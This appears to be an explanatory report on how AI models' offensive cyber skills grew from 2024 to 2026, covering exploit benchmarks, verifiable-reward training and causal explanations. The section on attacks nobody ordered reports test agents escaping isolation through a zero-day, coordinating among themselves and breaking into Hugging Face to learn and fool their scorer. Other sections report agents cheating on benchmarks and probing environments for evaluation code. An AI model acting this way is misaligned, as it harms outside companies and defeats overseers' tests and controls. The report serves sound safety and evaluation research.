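# Offensive cyber capability as a fast-growing AI misuse risk, 2024 to 2026

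## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

Offensive cyber capability is how much an AI model can do to break into or damage computer systems, as researchers measure it in tests. It rose quickly between 2024 and 2026. One explanation is that a break-in either works or fails and a computer program can often check which, so developers can let a model make thousands of practice attempts and train it on the ones that worked. A bolder claim is that this capability rose faster over those years than the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, or to persuade people on a mass scale, because success in an attack is so much easier to check.

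The claim rests on a general idea about AI training that isn't specific to security. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task suits training best when everyone agrees what a good solution is, checks take seconds, many checks can run at once, their results closely track real quality, and solutions can be ranked. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of ability as a result, with digital skills ahead of physical ones because trial and error is much faster on a computer. The evidence for this "law" is weaker than the name suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But Wei also notes that a test without an easy check would struggle to become popular, so there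 are few measurements of the hard-to-check tasks where AI should lag.

The question matters for how governments and companies prepare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If AI continues to improve mainly at tasks whose answers a machine can check, its misuse for cyberattacks may grow faster than other kinds of misuse, and faster than governments and companies can prepare for it.

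### Flaws, attacks and tests

Suppose a museum sells tickets through a web form that the programmer forgot to make reject negative numbers. A visitor who orders minus two tickets receives a refund for tickets nobody bought. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The order for minus two tickets is an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to cause an unauthorised effect. The definition of *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code, so a cashier's habit of paying refunds without checking receipts would also count.

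The flaw is a zero-day as long as the firm that wrote the form does not know about the missing rule. Definitions vary slightly. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires the flaw to be previously unknown, while *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, counts a flaw only if attackers used it before the public could get a fix. Google's figures therefore leave out flaws that a friendly researcher finds and the maker repairs in time. Once the firm has published its fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, and every museum that has not yet installed the fix remains open to attack. According to Charrier and colleagues, the time between the announcement of an n-day and its widespread use by several groups is getting shorter.

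Researchers cannot test a model's attacks on real museums, so they build imitations. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model faces something like a copy of the ticket site with a secret string, the flag, hidden where only a successful attacker could read it. A cyber range is larger and would imitate the museum's whole network, with office computers and a payroll server behind the ticket site. The attacker would have to work from one machine to the next. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a range that imitates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

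Both kinds of test leave out parts of a real attack. A CTF task usually isolates one skill. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. Nobody monitors the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company, so AISI would not say whether a model that completes a range could also break into a well-defended system.

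### Two stages of training

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about programming, and about computer security too unless developers filtered that material out. But pretraining mostly rewards imitating the text and gives the model little practice at completing long tasks.

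Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and error. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one version, the scores reflect human preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the score, for instance by running tests on code the model has written. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the model can make a great many of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using this method for security. The model receives a software project and a known bug and must write an input that triggers the bug, and an automatic check of that input determines the reward. This later stage of training has also become more important generally. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques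 applied after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

### Capability, uplift, risk and harm

A test score measures capability but not uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. Measuring uplift takes a comparison group. In a biology study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with help from leading AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of producing a feasible set of instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the result would correspond to about 54% of the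 AI group. Uplift also depends on the user. A professional intruder with good tools may gain little from a model that greatly extends what a beginner can do.

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people deliberately using AI to do damage. NIST's general definition of risk, quoted by the information-sharing body ND-ISAC, combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. For AI misuse, that likelihood depends on the model's capability, who has access to it, whether they intend harm, and how exposed the targets are. IEEE points out that a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. Observed harm is damage that has already happened and that someone has noticed.

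A model's capability can increase without an increase in successful attacks. If a model gets into 5 of every 100 unpatched servers it attacks, criminals who use it on 2,000 such servers get into 100. The next model gets into 10 of every 100, so by this measure capability has doubled. If the owners have meanwhile patched half of the servers, 1,000 remain, and the criminals again get into 100. The total also stays at 100 if no one patches anything but the developer gives the new model only to vetted defenders, because the criminals still have only the old one.

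Harm can also rise while capability stays the same. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) stress that attackers will tolerate constant failure if each attempt costs almost nothing. If the old model became cheap enough for criminals to attack 20,000 servers, they would get into 1,000 with no improvement in skill. This part of the position paper relies more on economic reasoning than on measured attacks, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

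The real figures up to 2025 look something like the flat case. AISI found that models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. Over a similar period, the number of zero-days that Google saw attackers exploit went from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. This isn't much reassurance, because Google counts flaws rather than victims, leaves out n-days, and can only include what somebody detected. The series also ends before the most capable cyber models of 2026 existed.

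Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found very large leaps in the cyber skill of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but still expected the two models' effect up to July to have been mainly good for security (*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Both companies had restricted access to those abilities, and the number of serious flaws that software makers disclosed and patched had risen sharply. This is an informed opinion about the balance of effects, and it would no longer hold if equally capable models became available to everyone.

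### The claim in five premises

The claim runs together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. A program can check automatically whether an exploit succeeded.
2. Training that rewarded checked success raised the skill of AI models at attacking computers.
3. That skill rose steeply from 2024 to 2026, in tests and against real software.
4. Attackers have taken it up.
5. The risks from biological, chemical and persuasive misuse rose more slowly.

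That security suits training on automatically checked tasks does not establish the causal premise that such training produced the rise in attack skills. Security does look well suited to it, since a program can observe success at many stages of an attack, as notes by AI Engineer (2026) on a talk by David Brumley point out. But Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber skills, credits a combination of causes. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, which Irregular attributes to better reasoning, better-curated training data and changes in the software and tools around the model. Zhuo and colleagues note that finding and exploiting flaws resembles ordinary software development, at which AI agents were already strong. On that account, attack skills could have arrived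 largely as a by-product of training models to program. Programming is also easy to check, so training on checkable tasks would still explain the rise, but leaving attack tasks out of training would do little to limit these skills.

Evidence that AI systems have offensive cyber skills does not show that attackers are using them. Google has reported an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop, but one case cannot establish how common this is.

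The comparison with other risks is probably the weakest point, since the fields have no common unit. Success rates on CTF tasks and scores on biology questions are both percentages but have little else in common. The starting points also differ. In AISI's tests, models outperformed biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions as early as 2024, before any model could complete an expert-level cyber task. A skill that starts lower can improve faster without being more dangerous. Even a fair comparison of skills would not be enough to compare risks, for the reasons the server example illustrates.

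### Attacks that nobody ordered

Misuse requires a person who wants the damage, but AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out many steps with little supervision, have also attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. The clearest case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws on a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of that ability, and had cut off their direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that the agents used a zero-day in an internal software server to get online, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

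OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the test solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the transcripts at OpenAI's offices and came to the somewhat different view that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that appeared impossible.

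Sources disagree about how to describe this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to press accounts of models "going rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about where responsibility lies. They also argue that the models simply did as instructed and had no grasp of what their operators intended, but this fits the transcripts less well. Wijk and colleagues found agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined it anyway.

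The incident is strong evidence for the capability part of the misuse claim, because the agents got into a real company's systems rather than a laboratory copy. It doesn't show whether criminals have taken up the same skills. Misuse and incidents like this one also need different remedies. Restricting access can keep a model out of criminal hands, but the model mainly responsible here was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's review also found that attempts to probe the test environment and look for evaluation code became more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. The training had reinforced these attempts, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

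## Why a successful exploit can be checked by a machine

An exploit has an unauthorised effect, which a program can look for. The automatic scorer that OpenAI's agents aimed to fool in July 2026 relies on this. Heelan describes a similar check in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan had AI agents write exploits for a small interpreter, a program that runs code in the web language JavaScript and that normally cannot open a network connection. The checking program waited for a connection. If one arrived, the exploit had worked, and nobody had to read its code to find out.

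### Four kinds of check

The most familiar check is the flag from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret string as the flag, which the model can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. The scorer compares the string the model submits with the original. A new flag is generated each time, so the model cannot have memorised it. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, most cyber benchmarks check the outcome this way and ignore the method, because there are many ways to break into a program.

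A memory-error detector looks instead for a program accessing memory outside the space it has reserved. Programs in the languages C and C++ can do this by mistake because they read and write memory by address. Developers can build such a program with AddressSanitizer, which watches memory accesses and stops the program with a report when one goes out of bounds. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the tool perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones. They reported 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, and all turned out to be real.

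A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker can exploit it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build a working exploit from it. They still paid contractors to judge severity. The contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

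Another method is to run the same input on two versions of a program, one with the flaw and one with the fix. If only the flawed version crashes, the input has almost certainly reached that flaw. This method needs a fix, so it works for n-days but not for unfixed zero-days. It also misses flaws that produce wrong results without a crash, which *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found to be common in the part of a browser that translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running.

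The strictest check is a challenge that only a working exploit can meet. To test an exploit meant to read any part of a program's memory, the scorer writes a random number somewhere that JavaScript is not allowed to access, gives the exploit the address, and checks whether it returns the number. The scorer then repeats the challenge with a new number and a new memory layout. Lee and Brumley give credit only if the exploit passes all three rounds. In 429 submissions, a model had written a fixed memory address into its code, and none earned credit for doing so. The rule also denies credit to exploits that work one time in three, although these might still be useful to a criminal.

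### Scoring partial progress

ExploitBench combines these checks. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and starts the model with the fix for each flaw. Lee and Brumley divide the path from that fix to full control into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 the highest.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the model's code must do | How the scorer checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
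| 5 | 2 | Reach the function and lines that the fix changed | A tool records which lines ran |
| 4 | 3 | Trigger the flaw | AddressSanitizer, and comparison of the flawed and fixed versions |
| 3 | 4 | Control memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area for a page's data | Random challenges |
| 2 | 5 | Locate, read and write memory outside the sandbox | Random challenges |
| 1 | 2 | Redirect the program, then run the attacker's own code | The program jumps to a random address, then sets a random label that JavaScript cannot set |

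No person or AI model judges the result. Each scoring call runs V8 twelve times and takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The model can call the scorer any number of times and keeps any credit it has earned. Epoch AI's overall score is the average fraction of capabilities a model demonstrates, so a model that demonstrates eight of the 16 on every flaw would score 50%.

Partial credit is particularly useful for training. If a model gains full control in only one of 10,000 attempts, a pass-or-fail score gives the other 9,999 zero, so near misses count the same as hopeless attempts in training. With 16 capabilities, an attempt that earns nine of them gets a higher score than one that earns three. Lee and Brumley also stress that their scorer gives the same submission the same result every time, while an AI judge may not, which would add noise to the training.

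The scale is uneven, though, because the bottom tier mostly requires the model to read the fix, and nearly every model managed that on nearly every flaw. An average over 16 capabilities can therefore make a model that never breaks out of the sandbox look closer to a dangerous one than it is.

### Unintended solutions

A check can confirm that an exploit worked without showing how the model achieved it. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks specifies a flaw that the model should exploit. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues read some of the other transcripts and found that the model had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the intended flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used unintended flaws even more often, with only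 120 of its 210 flags captured through the intended one.

No simple program could tell these cases apart, so Wang and colleagues used AI agents as judges. Each judge reads the record of an attempt and decides whether the exploit really used the intended flaw. On 58 attempts that human experts had labelled, a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and its only errors were to pass 2 of the 28 exploits that the experts had rejected. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 would be mistakes. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that most of the gap between 157 and 226 is real.

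In the 69 other captures, the model also ran code that it had no right to run, and an attacker wouldn't care which flaw made that possible. The distinction matters to a defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, and to a researcher who wants to compare models on equal tasks. For someone training a model to break into software, capturing the flag through any flaw would be a good enough reward.

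A check can also pass when the model has not shown the skill at all, which is worse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test records in late 2025 and found several such cases. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had looked up published solutions to CTF puzzles online, and in some cases copied the flag. Other agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. In CVE-Bench, a test built on known flaws in real software, one task required the model to send a crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes another loophole, in which agents contacted a server directly when the task was to make the web application contact it. Closing that loophole lowered agents' success rates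 by up to 10%.

CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. For example, agents frequently guessed flags but never got one right. AISI has since reported that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. Loopholes matter even more in training, because training reinforces whatever passes the check. Once someone notices them, most of the loopholes described here are easy to fix, for example by cutting off internet access or generating a new flag for each attempt.

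### What attackers need beyond an exploit

Even some software flaws lack a good automatic check. The museum ticket form that pays refunds for negative tickets never crashes or touches forbidden memory, so AddressSanitizer would report nothing. Security researchers call this a logic flaw, a gap between what the code does and what its owners meant it to do. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for such flaws. A programmer could write an automatic check that no visitor receives more money than they have paid. But somebody would first have to think of that rule, and anyone who had thought of it would probably have built it into the form already.

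Operating inside a live network is harder to check for a different reason. Heelan points out that an exploit writer can fail thousands of times on a private computer and then use the one version that works. An intruder in a company's network cannot retry this way, because one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation. This problem affects gaining initial entry, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out.

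Developers can simulate part of an intruder's work. A program can easily check whether a file has left a simulated network, or whether a particular security product raised an alarm. But the result holds only for the defences in the simulation. Real defenders change their tools and investigate odd events, and the intruder rarely knows what they are watching. Heelan says his experiments provide less information about these tasks, but he would find it strange if AI could not do them. He suggests watching whether AI can run a company's live servers, a legitimate job with the same difficulty, where one mistake can delete the main database. If companies start selling agents that do this job without human help, similar models can probably do much of an intruder's work too. When he wrote, he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

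Profit can be checked automatically in at least one case. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes SCONE-bench, a test in which models attack smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The model works on a local copy, and its score is the value of the simulated funds it steals, converted into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Profit can be measured this way because the software itself holds the money. A gang that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom earns nothing unless the hospital decides to pay, and no test on a copy of the hospital's network can predict that decision. Such a test also can't check whether the gang chose a good target, because that depends on what the victim can afford and how badly it needs its files.

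ExploitBench also does not measure much of what makes an exploit usable in a real attack, such as whether it can evade security software, keep its access or work when the attacker is unsure which version the target runs. Lee and Brumley warn against reading its scores as a rate of successful attacks.

### Feedback in biology, chemistry and persuasion

Attempting an exploit takes far more time and money than checking whether it worked. GPT-5.5's successful attempts on ExploitGym took about 50 minutes and cost about $23 on average. A developer with enough computers can run thousands of attempts at once.

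A program can mark biology questions just as quickly if it has an answer key, and it can compare a predicted protein shape with one that scientists have already measured. But a laboratory procedure has to be tested in a laboratory. The non-experts in AISI's virus study produced written instructions, and following them would take trained people, living cells and probably weeks. If each result took two weeks, a team could make at most 26 successive revisions in a year, whereas hour-long attempts would allow 8,760. The team could run many experiments at once, but each would need its own materials and a person or robot to handle them.

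Chemistry is usually faster, because many reactions finish in hours and don't depend on anything growing. But someone still has to obtain the ingredients, carry out the reaction and analyse the product. Working with highly toxic substances also requires special facilities and legal permission. In both fields, the outcome that matters for misuse is a weapon that harms people, and no legitimate developer could use that as a training reward.

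Testing persuasion requires human participants but no laboratory. A researcher might ask participants for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. Each conversation takes only minutes, but opinions vary and people change their minds for other reasons, so the researcher needs many participants and a comparison group. Learning whether an effect lasts takes weeks. A cheaper test might use a program to count clicks or a second AI model to play the listener, but people can click without changing their beliefs, and the second model may respond to arguments that don't persuade people. Judged by cost and delay alone, persuasion is probably closer to security than biology is.

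### A property of security, or of its tests?

Programs can check some of the work in each of these fields but miss important parts of security, so checkability doesn't cleanly separate cyberattacks from biological attacks. Security differs in how close the test can be to the real thing. ExploitBench uses V8 as browsers run it, with its normal defences switched on, so an exploit that works in the test has a good chance of working on the same version elsewhere. An automatic check in security can therefore cover an actual step of an attack. Automatic checks in biology mostly cover knowledge about a step, since correctly answering a question about a virus doesn't produce one.

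This advantage depends on how closely the copy matches the real system. ExploitGym's main results come from targets with several standard defences switched off, and most of the successful exploits failed when Wang and colleagues switched those defences on.

The preference for easily checked tests that Wei describes also shapes security research. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory flaws partly because such flaws are easy to verify. Making exploits checkable can also take hard work. Lee and Brumley added about 1,000 lines of code to V8 to make their scorer possible, and a different JavaScript engine would need its own version of the final check. Similar effort could make more of biology checkable, for instance with automated laboratories, but experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow.

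Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found logic flaws, even though there is no reliable check for them. These included several ways for an outsider to become an administrator of a web application without logging in properly. They gave no details that others could examine, because developers had not yet fixed any of the web application logic flaws reported to them. If the finding is right, models can become good at attack tasks that are hard to check, and defenders cannot assume that models will remain unable to do them.

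## Whether training on checkable tasks caused the rise

If Mythos Preview can find logic flaws that no program reliably detects, it probably learned part of its skill from something other than training that scored its exploits. Developers may have rewarded models directly for breaking into software, but rewarding them for ordinary programming may also have produced skills that carry over to attacks.

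### How a score changes a model

In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model attempts the same task several times and a checker scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour the successful attempts. The formula in *DéjàQ* (2026) adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

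Success means more on a hard task than on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, allows for that by comparing each attempt with the others at the same task. Every attempt gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If a model makes eight attempts at an exploit and one works, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If seven had worked, each success would get about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65, so an attempt with the rarer outcome has a stronger effect on the weights.

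The algorithm normally applies an attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote during it. This is crude because it also reinforces the pointless searching in a successful attempt, which may last an hour. *MiMo-V2.6*, which covers two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training that partly fixes this by withholding credit from malformed commands even when the attempt succeeds.

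If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *MiMo-V2.6* makes 16 attempts per task and by default discards any group whose rewards are all the same. If a model writes a working exploit once in 10,000 tries, only about one in 625 groups of 16 would contain a success, compared with more than half for a model that succeeds 5% of the time.

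Graded tasks avoid this problem. Suppose none of the eight attempts gains full control on ExploitBench, but seven earn 3 of the 16 capabilities and one earns 9. The formula gives the best attempt +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same values as if the best had fully succeeded and the others had completely failed. *Mastermind* (2026) uses graded rewards with CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. Its training changes how the system chooses a strategy but not the model that carries it out. In *Minerva* (2026), a model analyzing attack reports can similarly earn partial credit for an answer close to the correct category of technique.

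Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally. If better pretraining raised a model's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20, the same reinforcement learning that had achieved almost nothing would start to work. It would then make little sense to ask what percentage of the improvement each stage caused, because neither would have produced it alone.

### Direct training on security tasks

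Practice on security tasks clearly improves models that start well behind the best. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues turned 658 old CTF challenges into self-contained practice environments. Their software set up each one in half a second, which can take an expert an hour. Two existing models, sometimes given hints from published solutions, solved 274 of the challenges. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, 486 in total, and trained three smaller models to imitate them. The largest of the three, with 32 billion weights, raised its average score on three other CTF tests from 22.0% to 31.9%. The other two gained 5.6 percentage points each.

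This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, because the flag check only selected which attempts to copy and the models learned nothing from failures. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) adds that nobody examines how an attempt reached the flag before it becomes training material, so a model could learn to imitate a shortcut. The two models that supplied the attempts averaged 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tests, so the largest model trained on those attempts did little more than match the better of the two. The most capable models have no better model to copy, so their skill must have come from somewhere else.

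A comparison with *Cyber-Zero* (2025) also raises doubts about how much the automatic check contributed. *Cyber-Zero* trained models of the same three sizes on 9,464 simulated attempts, without running the challenges. Its largest model averaged 33.4%, slightly better than the largest model trained on checked attempts. Checking seems to have made training far more efficient, since 486 checked examples did nearly as well as 9,464 simulated ones. But these results don't show that checking produced a skill that unchecked training could not.

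Later projects are much larger. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) collected 164,269 attempts that had passed a check, in environments ranging from CTF puzzles to device firmware. Three models trained on these attempts improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTF tests. Li and colleagues are an independent team of seven, so small groups can do this kind of direct training.

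*MiMo-V2.6* is a better test of the causal claim because it used reinforcement learning. In its security tasks, the model has to trigger a specific bug. A large program may contain dozens of other crashes, so the checker gives a reward only if the type and location of the error match the original crash report. OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for automatically testing open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of suitable bugs, but security made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 68% for coding. Each round of training had 1,568 tasks, including roughly 60 security tasks with 1,000 attempts.

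The larger of the two models, Pro, scored 94.0 on CyberGym, compared with 40.0 for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, where the model must turn a flaw into a working exploit, the score rose from 0.2 to 17.8. But the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, also rose sharply, from 19.0 to 71.9. Xiaomi changed much else between the two generations, so the 4% cannot be credited with the whole improvement in security.

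The smaller model, Flash, scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly above Pro, but only 6.0 on ExploitGym, where Pro was about three times as successful. Both models had practised triggering known bugs and became very good at it, but ExploitGym tests the further step of turning a bug into control of a program. Direct practice probably explains much of the CyberGym result, but exploitation seems to have needed more than practice at triggering bugs.

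At least one leading developer has also trained for security directly. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*.

### Skills that carry over from programming

Anthropic gives a different account of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train it for its security skills, and that these followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because repairing a program and attacking it require much of the same work. To fix a crash, a programmer has to work out which input causes it and what the program does to its memory, and an attacker needs the same information. Autonomy helps because an exploit rarely works the first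 time, so the model must read the error, change something and try again, perhaps for hours.

The word "explicitly" still allows for indirect training, though. A model trained on programming tasks that involve repairing security flaws learns about those flaws, whether or not anyone labels the tasks as security training.

Anthropic made a stronger statement about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training both this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Attack skills rose steeply between the two anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives these results, with the more capable Mythos 5 for comparison:

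| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploits that ran the attacker's own code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model found at least a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which it took control of the program's execution | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

The comparison between the two Opus models is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question. Anthropic did not deliberately train either model on security tasks, so such training cannot explain the increase from 2 exploits to 99. AISI's tests support the same conclusion, because they found that an early version of Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks.

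Security knowledge could still have reached Opus 5 by other routes. Its training data extends to May 2026 and may include public discussion of the flaws in these tests. Some of the data came from other AI models, and training on it could have transferred their security skills. Neither route seems likely to account for most of such a large jump, but outsiders cannot check because the training data is secret.

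Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but exploits far fewer of them, which resembles the gap between Xiaomi's two models. Mythos 5 might be larger, or Anthropic might have given it more practice with exploits. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so either could explain the gap.

*Cyber-Zero* contains the best evidence that skill in programming does not automatically carry over to security. It tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model with extra training in software engineering, which did worse on every CTF test than the general-purpose model of the same size and family. *Cyber-Zero* concludes that skills in debugging and code completion do not transfer to security, but this case is too limited to support that conclusion. Other models in the same series failed even to follow instructions, which suggests that their training had fitted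 them too narrowly to software engineering. SWE-agent-LM-32B could still follow basic instructions, so that failure does not explain its poor results, but its training may have been too narrow in less obvious ways. The result shows that practice in programming can fail to carry over, but it is weak evidence about a far more capable model with much broader training.

Anthropic also told ITPro that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7 during training, meaning to reduce them relative to its other skills. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*) read the published results as showing cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 and better capabilities overall. So a developer may be able to hold attack skills back for one release. The large gain in attack skills with Opus 5 a few months later suggests that leaving security tasks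 out of training does not have the same effect.

Training on programming tasks can also accidentally teach a model something close to intrusion. In *MiMo-V2.6*, agents that were supposed to repair a program sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the official fix. Xiaomi used a separate agent to search the training environments for such loopholes, and it found many that the developers had missed. Xiaomi closed these and kept confirmed cheating below 2% of attempts. If a developer is less careful, the reward for a coding task may reinforce the habit of probing a computer for things the model was not supposed to reach, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack.

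### Growth in security and in software

Timing offers another way to compare the explanations. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared at the start of that period. AISI compares the cyber estimate with a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software tasks, based on measurements by the research organisation METR over a similar period.

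These rates correspond to roughly sixfold growth per year in security and sevenfold growth in software. The difference is too small to mean much, since leaving out a single model can move AISI's estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If training specifically on attacks had driven the rise in cyber skills, they would probably have grown faster than general software skills, and until early 2026 they did not. This fits the carry-over explanation well, but it doesn't prove that rewards for programming were responsible, because larger models or better pretraining data would also have improved both skills together.

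The arrival of reasoning models is suggestive for the same reason, but AISI's data cannot show a clear change in the growth rate at that date. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and it has even fewer models for estimating earlier periods. Growth has been fast since reasoning models appeared, but there is too little data to say that they caused it to speed up.

OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex indicates that, before February 2026, the company had not released a model that it had trained directly to identify vulnerabilities. At 4.7 months per doubling, the 14 months from December 2024 to February 2026 contain about three doublings, an eightfold increase. Direct training to identify vulnerabilities therefore cannot have driven OpenAI's part of that increase, although earlier models may have practised on CTF puzzles or other security tasks that OpenAI's description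 doesn't cover.

This may have changed since. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, greatly exceeded AISI's earlier trend in security, while adding Mythos Preview to METR's data only shortened the doubling time for software from 4.2 to 4 months. Attack skills may have begun to benefit from something that ordinary programming does not. But AISI's estimates for the two models are very uncertain, because the models completed nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

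### Pretraining, computing power and tools

The most obvious alternative explanation is that models got larger. The results for Flash and Pro suggest that size matters for exploitation, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the new Flash beat the previous generation's Pro on ExploitGym by 6.0 to 0.2. That improvement could have come from reinforcement learning or from better pretraining.

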